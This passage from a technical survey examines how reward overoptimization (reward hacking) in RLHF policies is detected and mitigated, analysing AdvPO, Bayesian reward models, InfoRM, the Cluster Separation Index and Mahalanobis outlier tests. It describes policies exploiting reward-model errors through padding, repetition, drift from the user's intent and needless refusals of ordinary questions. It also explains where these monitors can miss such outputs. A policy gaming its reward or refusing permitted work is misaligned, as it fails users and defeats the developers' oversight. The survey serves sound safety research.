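$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\|w-\hat w\|_{M_D}\le b}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w\cdot h(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot h(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

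Here $\|w-\hat w\|_{M_D}$ is the same weighted distance as before, and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt, such as the response that people chose in the preference data. Solving the inner minimisation at every step sounds expensive, but it has an exact solution. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The first two terms, under the worst weights, then equal

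$$\hat w\cdot g \;-\; b\,\sqrt{g^{\top}M_D^{-1}g}$$

The penalty therefore depends on the uncertainty of the average embedding, not the average of the individual uncertainties. In the first version of the example, with $b = 1$ and reference responses that average (0, 0), suppose half of the policy's responses are at (1, 3) and half at (1, −3). Each has an uncertainty of 3.00, so a penalty on each output would subtract 3.00 on average. But the average embedding is (1, 0), so AdvPO subtracts only 0.10. Lowering the second weight reduces the reward for half of the responses and raises it for the other half, so no single set of weights gives them all low rewards. If every response were at (1, 3), both methods would subtract 3.00.

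Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic than the penalty on each output. They see this as an advantage because too much pessimism can stop a policy from improving. But AdvPO doesn't assess outputs individually, so overoptimized responses can go unpenalized when their embeddings lie in opposite directions and cancel in the average.

The reference responses also limit the pessimism, because the policy only has to score higher than they do under the same weights. Without them, the worst weights may penalise a direction that good responses share. The comparison pushes the policy towards responses at least as good as the references, so it helps only if the references are reasonably good.

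In the simulation, ordinary PPO's gold reward peaked and then declined, while AdvPO stayed at a small KL divergence with a high gold reward, and its uncertainty remained stable. The researchers then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. If it contradicted itself or declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties:

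| AdvPO against | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 – 20.0 | 75 – 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 – 25.0 | 55 – 39 |
| Last-layer uncertainty subtracted from each output | 36.0 – 24.5 | 67 – 30 |
| Three 7-billion-parameter models, penalty on each output | 29.3 – 21.9 | 60 – 33 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 – 30.5 | 74 – 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but the uncertainty does not explain all of its advantage. On the summaries, AdvPO beat its own version without reference responses by about as much as it beat PPO. The comparison with PPO that also had reference responses best isolates the effect of the uncertainty, and AdvPO won it 55 to 39. With 100 posts, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

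The researchers also chose the final models differently. For PPO they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, while for AdvPO they looked for a high reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from a better choice of stopping point. That would still support the uncertainty score, by showing that it works as a run-level signal.

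### What the embedding has to contain

The method assumes that the embedding stays informative on responses unlike the training data. If the reward model maps a padded answer and a thorough one to nearly the same vector, both get nearly the same reward and uncertainty, and no choice of last-layer weights can separate them.

Zhang and colleagues support the assumption with earlier work on retraining last layers. In that work, researchers took a network that had learned a misleading correlation, retrained only its last layer on a small dataset without that correlation, and got a much more robust network. The embedding must therefore have contained the right information, even though the original last layer used it badly. This is decent evidence that the assumption holds under ordinary changes in the data, but weaker evidence that it holds for responses a policy has found by searching for the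 reward model's mistakes.

The theorem doesn't settle this either, because it assumes an infinitely wide network and only bounds the error from the embedding by a constant. The error can still vary between responses within that bound, so dropping the constant can hide real differences.

Even a good embedding does not protect against biased labels. Suppose the first entry in the first example measures length, which raters wrongly preferred. A very long response at (10, 0) then gets a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of only 1.00, because the data cover this direction well and the model has learned the raters' mistaken preference precisely. Ensembles also miss this kind of error.

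*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a different test of familiarity. It trains a small student model to predict a frozen embedding of familiar responses, then uses the student's prediction error on new responses as the uncertainty. This method does not require the reward to be linear in the embedding, although the paper's proof that it improves best-of-$n$ sampling assumes a simplified linear setting. The method could still miss a flaw in a response if the frozen embedding omits it.

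### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model replaces the single set of learned weights with a probability distribution over weights. The most common shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of a matrix $H$ that measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. For the last layer and the Bradley–Terry loss,

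$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i \sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,u_i u_i^{\top}$$

where $u_i$ is the chosen embedding minus the rejected one and $m_i$ is the difference between their rewards. The reward of a new response then has variance $h^{\top}H^{-1}h$, which is the square of Zhang and colleagues' score with a different matrix. A comparison counts most, with a factor of 0.25, when the model rates the two responses equally. The factor is only 0.018 when their rewards differ by 4.

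*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the same approximation to LoRA adapters after ordinary training and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. Adapters can modify earlier layers, so the uncertainty estimate includes some of the uncertainty about the embedding that a last-layer method leaves out.

More recent work often uses the uncertainty for purposes other than detection. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to an output layer of about 512 parameters to choose which comparisons people should label next. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations, so users can steer the reward model without retraining it.

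*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is the work closest to detection. Its method, SignCert-PO, measures how easily a response could change from better than average to worse than average. The measure is the smallest change in the output weights that would reverse the sign of the response's advantage, which is its reward relative to the average. This equals the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's embedding and the average embedding. The paper compares this measure with a Bayesian alternative, the probability that the sign is wrong.

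The choice matters in the two-dimensional example. If the average embedding is (0, 0), the smallest change that reverses the sign is 1.0 for the response at (2, 0) and 0.79 for the one at (1, 3), so the second looks only slightly more fragile. Under the Laplace approximation, the probability that a response is really below average is about one in a million for the first and 20% for the second. SignCert-PO's measure is simpler because it needs no summary of the preference data, but it treats every direction as equally uncertain.

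A Bayesian model of the reward can favor uncertain responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers a standard formulation in which the probability that a response is optimal is $e^{r/\beta}$, with rewards shifted so that the maximum is 0. Averaging over an uncertain reward raises the effective reward because the exponential function is convex. With $\beta = 1$, a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or −2 counts as −0.57, which is better than a certain reward of −1. A developer who wants to discourage uncertain responses has to add pessimism separately.

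*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) redesigns the reward as $r = \theta \cdot \Phi$, where $\theta$ is a vector of factor strengths for each response and $\Phi$ is a vector of factor weights shared by all responses. Both vectors have probability distributions, and their entries are non-negative and mostly close to zero. The reward is therefore a sum over a few factors, and training can remove a misleading factor by pushing its weight towards zero.

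With a 2-billion-parameter network and 40,000 comparisons, the model was 74.2% accurate on held-out comparisons, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. The correlation between length and reward also fell from 0.488 to 0.123 on a test set whose rejected responses were deliberately longer and better formatted.

The results for trained policies are less convincing. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over two starting models on eight benchmarks. But averaging the individual scores in their table gives gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2 points, and more than half of the larger gain comes from a single trivia benchmark. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, two expert judges preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time.

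These experiments measure accuracy, bias and the quality of trained policies. They do not test whether a wide distribution over a response's reward is a sign of overoptimization. The factors themselves might be more useful for detection. One factor that recurred across training runs corresponds to refusing unsafe requests, so a developer could look for harmless questions, like the one about chinchillas, where this factor supplies most of the reward.

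## An information-bottleneck reward model and the Cluster Separation Index

Miao and colleagues train a reward model, InfoRM, to compress each response, then look for overoptimized outputs among the compressed vectors. Uncertainty methods based on the last layer instead use the reward model's embedding as it is. Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM mainly to be harder to overoptimize. They began using it as a detector after noticing that overoptimized outputs tended to lie far from the others in its latent space.

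Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can reveal that many reward functions fit the same comparisons. InfoRM is designed to reduce this ambiguity by limiting how much information about a response the reward model can retain.

### What the bottleneck keeps

Let $X$ be the text that the reward model reads, $Y$ the human choice, and $S$ the latent vector that the network computes from $X$. InfoRM's objective is

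$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose people choose the first response in half of all comparisons. A latent vector that fully determines the choice then has 0.69 nats of information about it (a nat is 1.44 bits). A latent vector that predicts the choice with 75% accuracy has 0.13 nats, and one unrelated to the choice has none.

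The first term favours latent vectors that predict the choice. The second penalises any other information they carry about the text, such as its topic or wording. $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two terms and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy.

Miao and colleagues describe this as filtering out information irrelevant to human preferences. But the objective measures relevance only by the labels, so it can also preserve a bias that raters consistently share.

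### The training loss

Both terms depend on the distribution of all possible responses, so nobody can compute them directly. Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead, using a standard derivation from 2016.

The first step replaces the penalty term $I(X;S\mid Y)$ with the simpler $I(X;S)$. Because the network computes $S$ from $X$ alone, $I(X;S\mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$. The original penalty is therefore never larger than $I(X;S)$, so the replacement cannot raise the objective.

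The second step replaces two unknown distributions with ones that are easy to compute:

$$I(S;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid s)\big], \qquad I(X;S) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

In the first inequality, $q(y\mid s)$ is the probability the network assigns to the human choice given the latent vector. The entropy $H(Y)$ does not depend on the network, so it does not affect training. In the second inequality, $p(s\mid x)$ is the distribution of latent vectors for one input, and the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ replaces the unknown distribution of latent vectors over all inputs.

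The encoder that produces $p(s\mid x)$ is a language model with a new final layer. For a latent vector with 128 entries, this layer outputs 256 numbers, a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\tau_k$ for each entry. Training then draws each entry at random:

$$s_k = \mu_k + \tau_k\,\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Writing the draw this way lets training adjust $\mu_k$ and $\tau_k$ by gradient descent, even though the entry itself is random. A decoder $g$, which is a small neural network, turns the latent vector into the reward. With $c$ for the chosen response and $r$ for the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

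$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s^{c})-g(s^{r})\big)+\beta\big[K(x^{c})+K(x^{r})\big], \qquad K(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k\big(\mu_k^2+\tau_k^2-1-\log\tau_k^2\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. $K$ is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the standard normal, and it penalizes storing information. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information.

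Suppose one entry has a mean of 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its KL penalty is 0.82 per response, which adds 0.16 to the loss for the pair at $\beta = 0.1$. If the decoder outputs this entry as the reward, the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.15, which more than offsets the penalty. An entry that recorded the topic with the same precision would incur the same penalty. But both responses to a prompt usually share a topic, so the entry would not help predict the choice, and training would push it back towards pure noise.

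Storing a two-valued feature on its own can reduce the loss only if $(2p-1)^2 > \beta$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the feature points to the preferred response. At $\beta = 0.1$, $p$ has to be above about 66%. The bottleneck would then drop length as a feature if the longer response was preferred in 60% of comparisons, but could keep it if the share was 80%.

### Choosing the settings

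A developer using InfoRM has to choose $\beta$ and the number of latent entries. Miao and colleagues trained a policy against each version of InfoRM and asked GPT-4 to compare the policy's responses with the SFT model's. They used prompts from Anthropic-Harmless, the part of Anthropic's preference dataset that concerns harmful requests.

The best setting was 128 entries with $\beta = 0.1$, where the policy won 75.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. It won 60.8% with 16 entries and 64.8% with 512. The win rate was 70.4% at $\beta = 0.0001$, where the bottleneck has almost no effect, and 54.6% at $\beta = 2$.

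The results for large $\beta$ do not quite fit the formula. A latent vector can't contain more information about the choice than about the text, so storing nothing is optimal under the formula once $\beta$ reaches 1. A policy trained against such a reward model should do no better than the SFT model, yet at $\beta = 1$ it won 66.6% of comparisons. Perhaps the code averages $K$ over the entries instead of summing it, or one pass over the data was too short to reach the optimum. In either case, the 66% threshold above illustrates how the loss works but may not describe the trained model.

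### Does it resist overoptimization?

The simulations follow the design of Gao and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters. The gold reward model started from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. All prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating RLHF. Fine-tuning used 10,000 demonstrations, the comparisons used 20,000 prompts, and PPO used another 20,000. In one version of the comparisons, Miao and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels.

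With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward kept rising, and label noise made the fall worse. With InfoRM, both rewards rose throughout, with or without noise. A KL penalty helped the ordinary reward model up to a weight of 0.001, but higher weights limited the policy's improvement, and no weight did as well as InfoRM. Adding the bottleneck also raised the final gold reward by more than using a larger proxy did.

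The published paper shows these results as curves. An earlier draft, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), puts the improvement at roughly 50% with clean labels and 40% with noisy ones. The draft also reports a test in which PPO used prompts from Flan, a different instruction dataset. InfoRM's final gold reward was about 7% lower than on AlpacaFarm prompts, while the baselines' rewards were around 20% and 25% lower.

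For the experiments on real human preferences, the researchers used Vicuna as the SFT model and trained reward models of the same size. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies, again judging each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons the InfoRM policy won and lost. WARM averages the weights of several trained reward models to make a single one.

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
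|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5 – 12.0 | 54.2 – 13.3 | 45.1 – 23.5 | 70.4 – 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 49.0 – 19.5 | 44.3 – 11.4 | 38.5 – 26.3 | 68.6 – 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 – 23.8 | 49.3 – 15.9 | 37.3 – 24.9 | 61.4 – 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 – 25.5 | 49.3 – 12.2 | 30.3 – 29.2 | 63.1 – 18.3 |

These margins are large, even though each competing method ran with the learning rate and KL weight at which it did best. InfoRM also combines well with the other methods. An ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ordinary ensemble 48.7 to 15.6 on helpfulness. However, the researchers ran everything with a single random seed, so the results don't show how much the margins would vary between runs.

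InfoRM's lead was smallest on AlpacaFarm, where it almost disappeared against WARM. AlpacaFarm's prompts were the only ones in this comparison from outside the training data, so better generalisation should have helped most there.

InfoRM's generalisation looks better when measured by accuracy on held-out comparisons. On both halves of Anthropic's dataset, which resembles the training data, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model were 72 to 74% accurate and within half a percentage point of each other. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InfoRM was 46.9% accurate and the ordinary model 40.6%.

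On twelve sets of prompts, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained against the ordinary reward model. This is consistent with the bottleneck discarding information about length, but a policy that overoptimizes less for any other reason would also pad its responses less.

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on an earlier theorem in which the bound on a model's generalisation error grows with the amount of information its latent vector retains about the input. But that theorem covers only new inputs from the training distribution, and a policy's outputs leave that distribution during reinforcement learning.

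### Why overoptimized outputs might stand out

In an ordinary embedding, normal responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and this variation makes outliers harder to detect. The information bottleneck removes much of the variation, so a shift of the same size is easier to detect.

Suppose an ordinary embedding has 4,096 entries, each varying independently across normal responses with a standard deviation of 1. Two normal responses are then typically about 90.5 apart. If overoptimization shifts a response by 6 along one direction, its typical distance from a normal response rises only to 90.7. Now suppose the bottleneck leaves just four entries whose means vary. Normal responses are then typically about 2.8 apart, and the shifted response is about 6.6 from them.

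The shift should also remain after compression. A policy that optimizes against InfoRM can raise its reward only by changing the latent vector, because the decoder has no other input. The compression penalty pulls the training responses towards the origin, but it applies only while the reward model is being trained, so a new response can still land far from the origin.

This reasoning is weaker when the policy trains against a different reward model, as it did in most of the researchers' detection experiments with InfoRM. They recommend InfoRM's latent space as a monitor for any RLHF run, but InfoRM may discard the same information that makes the other reward model exploitable. Suppose an ordinary reward model overvalues length and the policy learns to pad its answers. If InfoRM has discarded length, a padded answer and a concise one get nearly the same latent vector. InfoRM would correctly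 give the padding no extra reward, but a monitor based on its latent space would also fail to detect it.

So whether overoptimized outputs become outliers is an empirical question, and answering it requires some way to label them.

### Labels from GPT-4

For the experiments on real preferences, which have no gold reward, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether each of the policy's responses showed signs of reward hacking. They drew up a list of symptoms from earlier papers, including those by Coste and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues, and wrote it into the prompt:

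- Excessive caution, where the response refuses an ordinary question because of exaggerated safety concerns.
- Departure from the user's intent, where much of the response has nothing to do with the question.
- Repetition, where the response restates the same content many times.

A response with any one of the symptoms counts as overoptimized. The refusal to discuss chinchillas would show all three. GPT-4 receives the question and the response and must answer "Yes", "No" or "Invalid".

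This procedure makes it practical to label thousands of responses. Miao and colleagues seem to have been the first to use it for this purpose, and they used it again in their 2025 follow-up. But it doesn't quite measure overoptimization as defined here. GPT-4 isn't given the reward, so it can't distinguish a response that earned a high score by exploiting an error from one that is bad for some other reason. It also can't identify an exploit that isn't on the list, such as a confident false claim in a short, relevant answer.

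The plots mark these labels only on the policy's responses. Labels for the SFT responses would make the results easier to interpret, because if the SFT responses near the centre of the latent space were often repetitive too, distance would be measuring something other than repetition.

### Plots of the latent space

Miao and colleagues collected responses to prompts from sixteen datasets, including Anthropic's two, FalseQA (questions with false premises), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), TruthfulQA, and WebGPT's long-form questions. For each dataset they made two plots of InfoRM's latent space, one for a policy trained against an ordinary reward model and one for a policy trained against InfoRM. Each plot shows the latent vectors of three groups of responses: those from the SFT model, those from the policy after reinforcement learning, and the policy's responses that GPT-4 had labelled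 as overoptimized.

With the ordinary reward model, most of the overoptimized responses lay well away from the SFT responses on every dataset. With InfoRM, there were far fewer outliers and overoptimized responses. Because the prompts were varied, the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one kind of question. However, the policies had trained on Anthropic's data, so the results on the sixteen datasets come from the same training runs and are not independent replications.

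The plots are t-SNE projections, which arrange points in two dimensions so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. t-SNE is good at showing that groups exist, but it distorts the distances between them, so a wide gap in the plot may not be wide in the latent space. The researchers also judged the plots by eye. They did not count how many overoptimized responses were outliers, or how many outliers were good responses, so the plots give neither recall nor a false positive rate. In their 2025 follow-up, Miao and colleagues measure distances in the latent space itself.

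On Anthropic-Harmless prompts, overoptimized responses were still outliers when the reward model's latent vector had 64 or 256 entries, and when $\beta$ was as low as 0.0001 or as high as 0.5. The researchers reasonably count this as evidence of robustness, but it also makes the explanation less clear. At $\beta = 0.0001$ the penalty on retained information is close to zero, so it can hardly be what makes the outliers visible. Compressing the response into a short vector may matter more, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding did not reliably correspond to overoptimized responses.

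### The Cluster Separation Index

The plots show outliers at one point in training. To follow a whole run, Miao and colleagues defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), a single number computed from the latent vectors of the policy's responses and the SFT model's responses to the same kind of prompts. It takes three steps:

1. Group the policy's latent vectors into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$ and compute the average position $c_i$ of each cluster.
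2. For each cluster, find the distance from $c_i$ to the nearest SFT response, $d_i = \min_{s \in S_{\mathrm{SFT}}} \|c_i - s\|$.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i$$

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses. Ninety form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest SFT response, and the other ten form a cluster at distance 6. The CSI is $90 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 6 = 18 + 60 = 78$. Most of the score comes from the ten outliers, the responses a monitor should be sensitive to.

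The CSI is a sum, so it grows with the number of responses. If the policy writes 200 responses with the same distribution, the CSI doubles to 156. A developer has to use the same number of responses at every checkpoint or divide the CSI by the number of responses. The score also depends on the scale of the latent space, so developers can't directly compare values from different reward models, and there is no natural threshold.

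One hundred responses in a single cluster at distance 0.78 also give a CSI of 78. That could be a harmless change of style across all responses, while the original example has ten extreme ones. The CSI cannot distinguish these cases or identify which responses are at fault, so it is a signal about runs rather than single outputs.

The CSI can also detect when the policy starts to write something new, but not when it writes something familiar far too often, because the second step uses only the nearest SFT response. If the SFT model produced even one response close to the distant cluster, that cluster's distance might fall from 6 to 0.2, and the CSI would drop from 78 to 20. This could easily happen with refusals, since an SFT model already refuses some harmful requests. If the encoder places those refusals near the policy's refusals of innocent questions, a large rise in needless refusals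 would barely change the score.

The earlier draft used a different formula, the Integrated Cluster Deviation Score, which added separate measures of two patterns Miao and colleagues had noticed in the plots. Sometimes a group of the policy's responses broke away from the rest, and sometimes all of them moved away from the SFT responses together. The first measure used the distance from each smaller cluster of policy responses to the largest one, weighted by size. The second used the distance between the policy's largest cluster and the SFT model's.

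The first part of the older score did not use the SFT model's responses. If the SFT model and the policy each wrote 90 ordinary answers and 10 legitimate refusals, the refusals would raise the score even though the policy behaved no differently from the SFT model. The CSI avoids this false alarm because it compares every cluster with the nearest SFT response, but the same rule makes it miss a rise in refusals.

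### Scattered outliers

The method uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that builds clusters from points with enough neighbours within a set radius. A developer doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm leaves points in sparse regions out of every cluster and labels them as noise. These points are important for detecting outliers because an overoptimized response that resembles nothing else is likely to be one of them.

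The formula does not specify how to handle noise points. The paper's pseudocode calls DBSCAN and then loops over every label it returns. Its commands follow those of scikit-learn, a software library in which all noise points share the label −1. If the released code works the same way, it treats the noise points as one cluster and averages their positions, however far apart they are.

Averaging the noise points together can hide them. Suppose the SFT responses surround the origin of a two-dimensional latent space, and four of the policy's responses are noise points at (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 6) and (0, −6). Their average is (0, 0), in the middle of the SFT responses, so they add almost nothing to the CSI. Leaving out the noise points wouldn't help, because they would then add nothing. Treating each noise point as a separate cluster would give each a distance of roughly 6 and a total of about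 24, which seems closer to what the index is meant to capture.

How much this matters depends on DBSCAN's radius, which the paper does not give. The pseudocode leaves the settings blank, and scikit-learn's defaults are a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of five points. That radius is very small for 128 dimensions. Even if every latent entry had a standard deviation of only 0.1, two typical responses would be 1.6 apart, and DBSCAN would label nearly everything as noise. The CSI would then reduce to the number of responses times the distance between their average and the nearest SFT response.

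Such a score could still rise during overoptimization, because outliers that lie in the same direction shift the average that way. So the published curves do not rule this out. Anyone using the CSI should check how many responses DBSCAN labels as noise before trusting the result.

### The jump in the index

Miao and colleagues tracked the CSI during PPO with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model. On Anthropic-Helpful prompts, the CSI stayed low for the first 600 steps, rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700, and remained high. Outliers also appeared in the latent-space plots when the CSI rose. With InfoRM as the reward model, the CSI was much lower throughout. The curves were similar on the other fifteen datasets.

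In the earlier draft, which used an older version of Vicuna, the older score increased by about 500% between steps 1,000 and 1,200. The two results come from different runs and formulas, so the difference in timing is not a contradiction. Both show a sudden jump, which suggests that the jump is not specific to one run or formula.

A jump in the CSI is convenient for developers because detecting it does not require a carefully chosen threshold, and the researchers use it to propose an automatic rule for stopping training. It is less clear what the jump proves about overoptimization. The researchers confirm it with the outliers in the plots, but the CSI and the plots are computed from the same latent vectors, so they were almost certain to agree. GPT-4's labels are better evidence because they do not depend on the latent space. They show that many of the outliers were bad responses, but not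 that the share of bad responses increased between steps 600 and 700.

The simulations have a gold reward at every step, so they could have shown whether the CSI jumps just as the gold reward peaks, which would make it a useful warning, or only long after the damage is done. But the paper reports the CSI only for the runs on real preferences, which have no gold reward. Quality may already have been declining for some time before step 600, especially if the first sign was mild padding that did not form a distant cluster.

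The low CSI of the policy trained against InfoRM also needs careful interpretation, because the same encoder supplies both the reward and the monitor. A flaw that the encoder does not represent would affect neither the reward nor the CSI. However, GPT-4 also found fewer overoptimized responses from this policy and preferred its answers, so the conclusion does not depend on the CSI alone.

The researchers also propose using the CSI to choose settings when there is no gold reward. Among the versions of InfoRM they tried, the one with 128 entries and $\beta = 0.1$ had the lowest CSI during training and the highest win rate. This is encouraging, although distances in latent spaces of different sizes are not strictly comparable. A low CSI cannot be the only criterion, because a policy that never learned anything would have the lowest CSI.

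Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor has some delay. Each measurement requires the policy to write responses to a set of test prompts and the reward model to encode them, so a developer will probably measure only at intervals and may learn of a problem well after it began. They call for lighter measures that work in real time. They tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters, and note that the win rates judged by GPT-4 depend on how they worded its prompt.

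## Statistical outlier tests in the compressed latent space

The CSI gives one score for a whole set of responses, so a developer can't use it to decide which ones to discard. In October 2025, Miao and colleagues replaced its clustering step with a statistical test on each response. The test measures how unusual the response's latent vector would be for a response from the SFT model. They also turned the distance used in the test into a training penalty, which they call information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularization.

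### The test

InfoRM first encodes a set of SFT responses and a set of the policy's responses as latent vectors. From the SFT vectors, a program computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a policy response with latent vector $s$ is then

$$D^2(s) = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

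If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the latent vector has entries. This turns the distance into a p-value, the probability that an SFT response would lie at least as far out. The last step is to count the policy's responses with a p-value below a threshold $\alpha$, such as 0.01:

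$$p_i = 1 - F_{\chi^2_k}\big(D^2(s_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,p_i < \alpha\,]$$

Here $k$ is the number of latent entries, $F$ is the cumulative distribution function, and $N$ is the number of policy responses. MOP stands for Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. The paper also calls it Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion, which describes it better.

Suppose the latent vectors have two uncorrelated entries with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $9/4 = 2.25$ and $9/0.25 = 36$. With two entries, the p-value is $e^{-D^2/2}$, which is about 0.32 for the first point and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for the second. Roughly a third of SFT responses would be at least as far out as (3, 0), and practically none as far out as (0, 3).

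Unlike the CSI, MOP doesn't grow with the number of responses, doesn't change when the latent space is rescaled, and has a natural baseline. If the policy still writes exactly like the SFT model, about 1% of responses should fall below the threshold. However, MOP counts a response just past the threshold as much as one ten times further away.

The test also gets weaker as the number of latent entries grows. With two entries, a response has to move about 2.9 standard deviations in one direction before the test flags it half the time. With 128 entries, the usual size of InfoRM's latent vector, it has to move about 6.4, because random variation in the other 127 directions adds to every response's distance. With the 4,096 entries of an ordinary embedding, it would have to move almost 15.

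### Two adjustments in the footnotes

The p-values are only right if the SFT vectors are roughly Gaussian, which they may not be if the SFT responses include both ordinary answers and refusals. Suppose the latent space has a single entry, where ordinary answers average 0 and refusals average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of SFT responses are refusals, the overall mean is 1 and the variance is 10. A typical refusal then has a squared distance of 8.1 and a p-value of 0.004, so the test flags it even though the SFT model writes refusals too. If 20% are refusals, the p-value rises to 0.05, and the test would flag hardly any refusals from a policy that refused every request.

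Miao and colleagues address the assumption in a footnote. They make the reference distribution approximately Gaussian by keeping only samples with a small enough Mahalanobis distance, which they call a "high-probability ellipsoid". This makes the calculation more stable, but by removing the SFT responses that fit the assumption worst. In the example with 10% refusals, a filter at the 99% level would remove most of the refusals, so later refusals, including those of harmful requests, would look even more extreme.

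The filter makes the test flag too many ordinary responses, even if the SFT vectors are perfectly Gaussian. Removing the most distant samples shrinks the estimated variance, so ordinary responses appear further out than they are. With two latent entries and a filter that keeps the inner 95%, the test would flag about 2% of ordinary responses instead of the intended 1%.

According to the other footnote, the researchers also apply a "locality-preserving mapping", which keeps close neighbours close, to the latent vectors before the test. They do this partly to make overoptimized responses easier to distinguish as outliers, but the footnote doesn't name the mapping. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a mapping can change the distances and the number of dimensions, and therefore every p-value. If the researchers picked the mapping because it separated the labelled responses well,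 the separation on those responses probably overstates how well the test would separate new ones. A developer who applied the formulas directly to InfoRM's latent vectors might get a weaker detector.

A smaller problem is that the InfoRM paper defines the latent vector used in the test by the same formula as in training, which adds random noise to every entry. A response near the threshold might therefore be flagged on one draw of the noise and not on the next. Using the encoder's mean vector would avoid this, but entries that the bottleneck has reduced to pure noise would then have almost no variance, and dividing by that variance would magnify tiny changes in them.

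### Evidence from four models

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations shared by users, and trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then ran PPO on prompts from both datasets in roughly equal numbers.

To test the distance, they plotted histograms of it for three groups of responses: the SFT model's responses, the policy's responses that GPT-4 had labelled as overoptimized, and the policy's other responses. GPT-4 used the same list of symptoms as in the 2024 paper. One of the paper's examples of an overoptimized response answers a question about weird Christmas traditions, then repeatedly wishes the user a happy holiday. Another answers a question about soil for cacti, then drifts into instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

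These histograms cover all four models on fifteen varied datasets. In every combination, the overoptimized responses had much larger distances than the policy's other responses, which stayed close to the SFT responses. That closeness is the more important result, because it means the test does not simply flag every change that training makes.

These histograms show actual distances, so they are better evidence than the t-SNE plots. But the paper doesn't report the shares of overoptimized and acceptable responses that fall below the 0.01 threshold, so the test has no published recall or false positive rate. The labels also cover only crude symptoms, so a response with a subtler flaw would count as normal in the histograms.

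During training with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and later rose sharply. The researchers tracked it on three datasets for all four models and on all fifteen datasets for Llama2-7B. They checked the rise against plots of the same latent vectors, as they did for the CSI, so the plots add little evidence.

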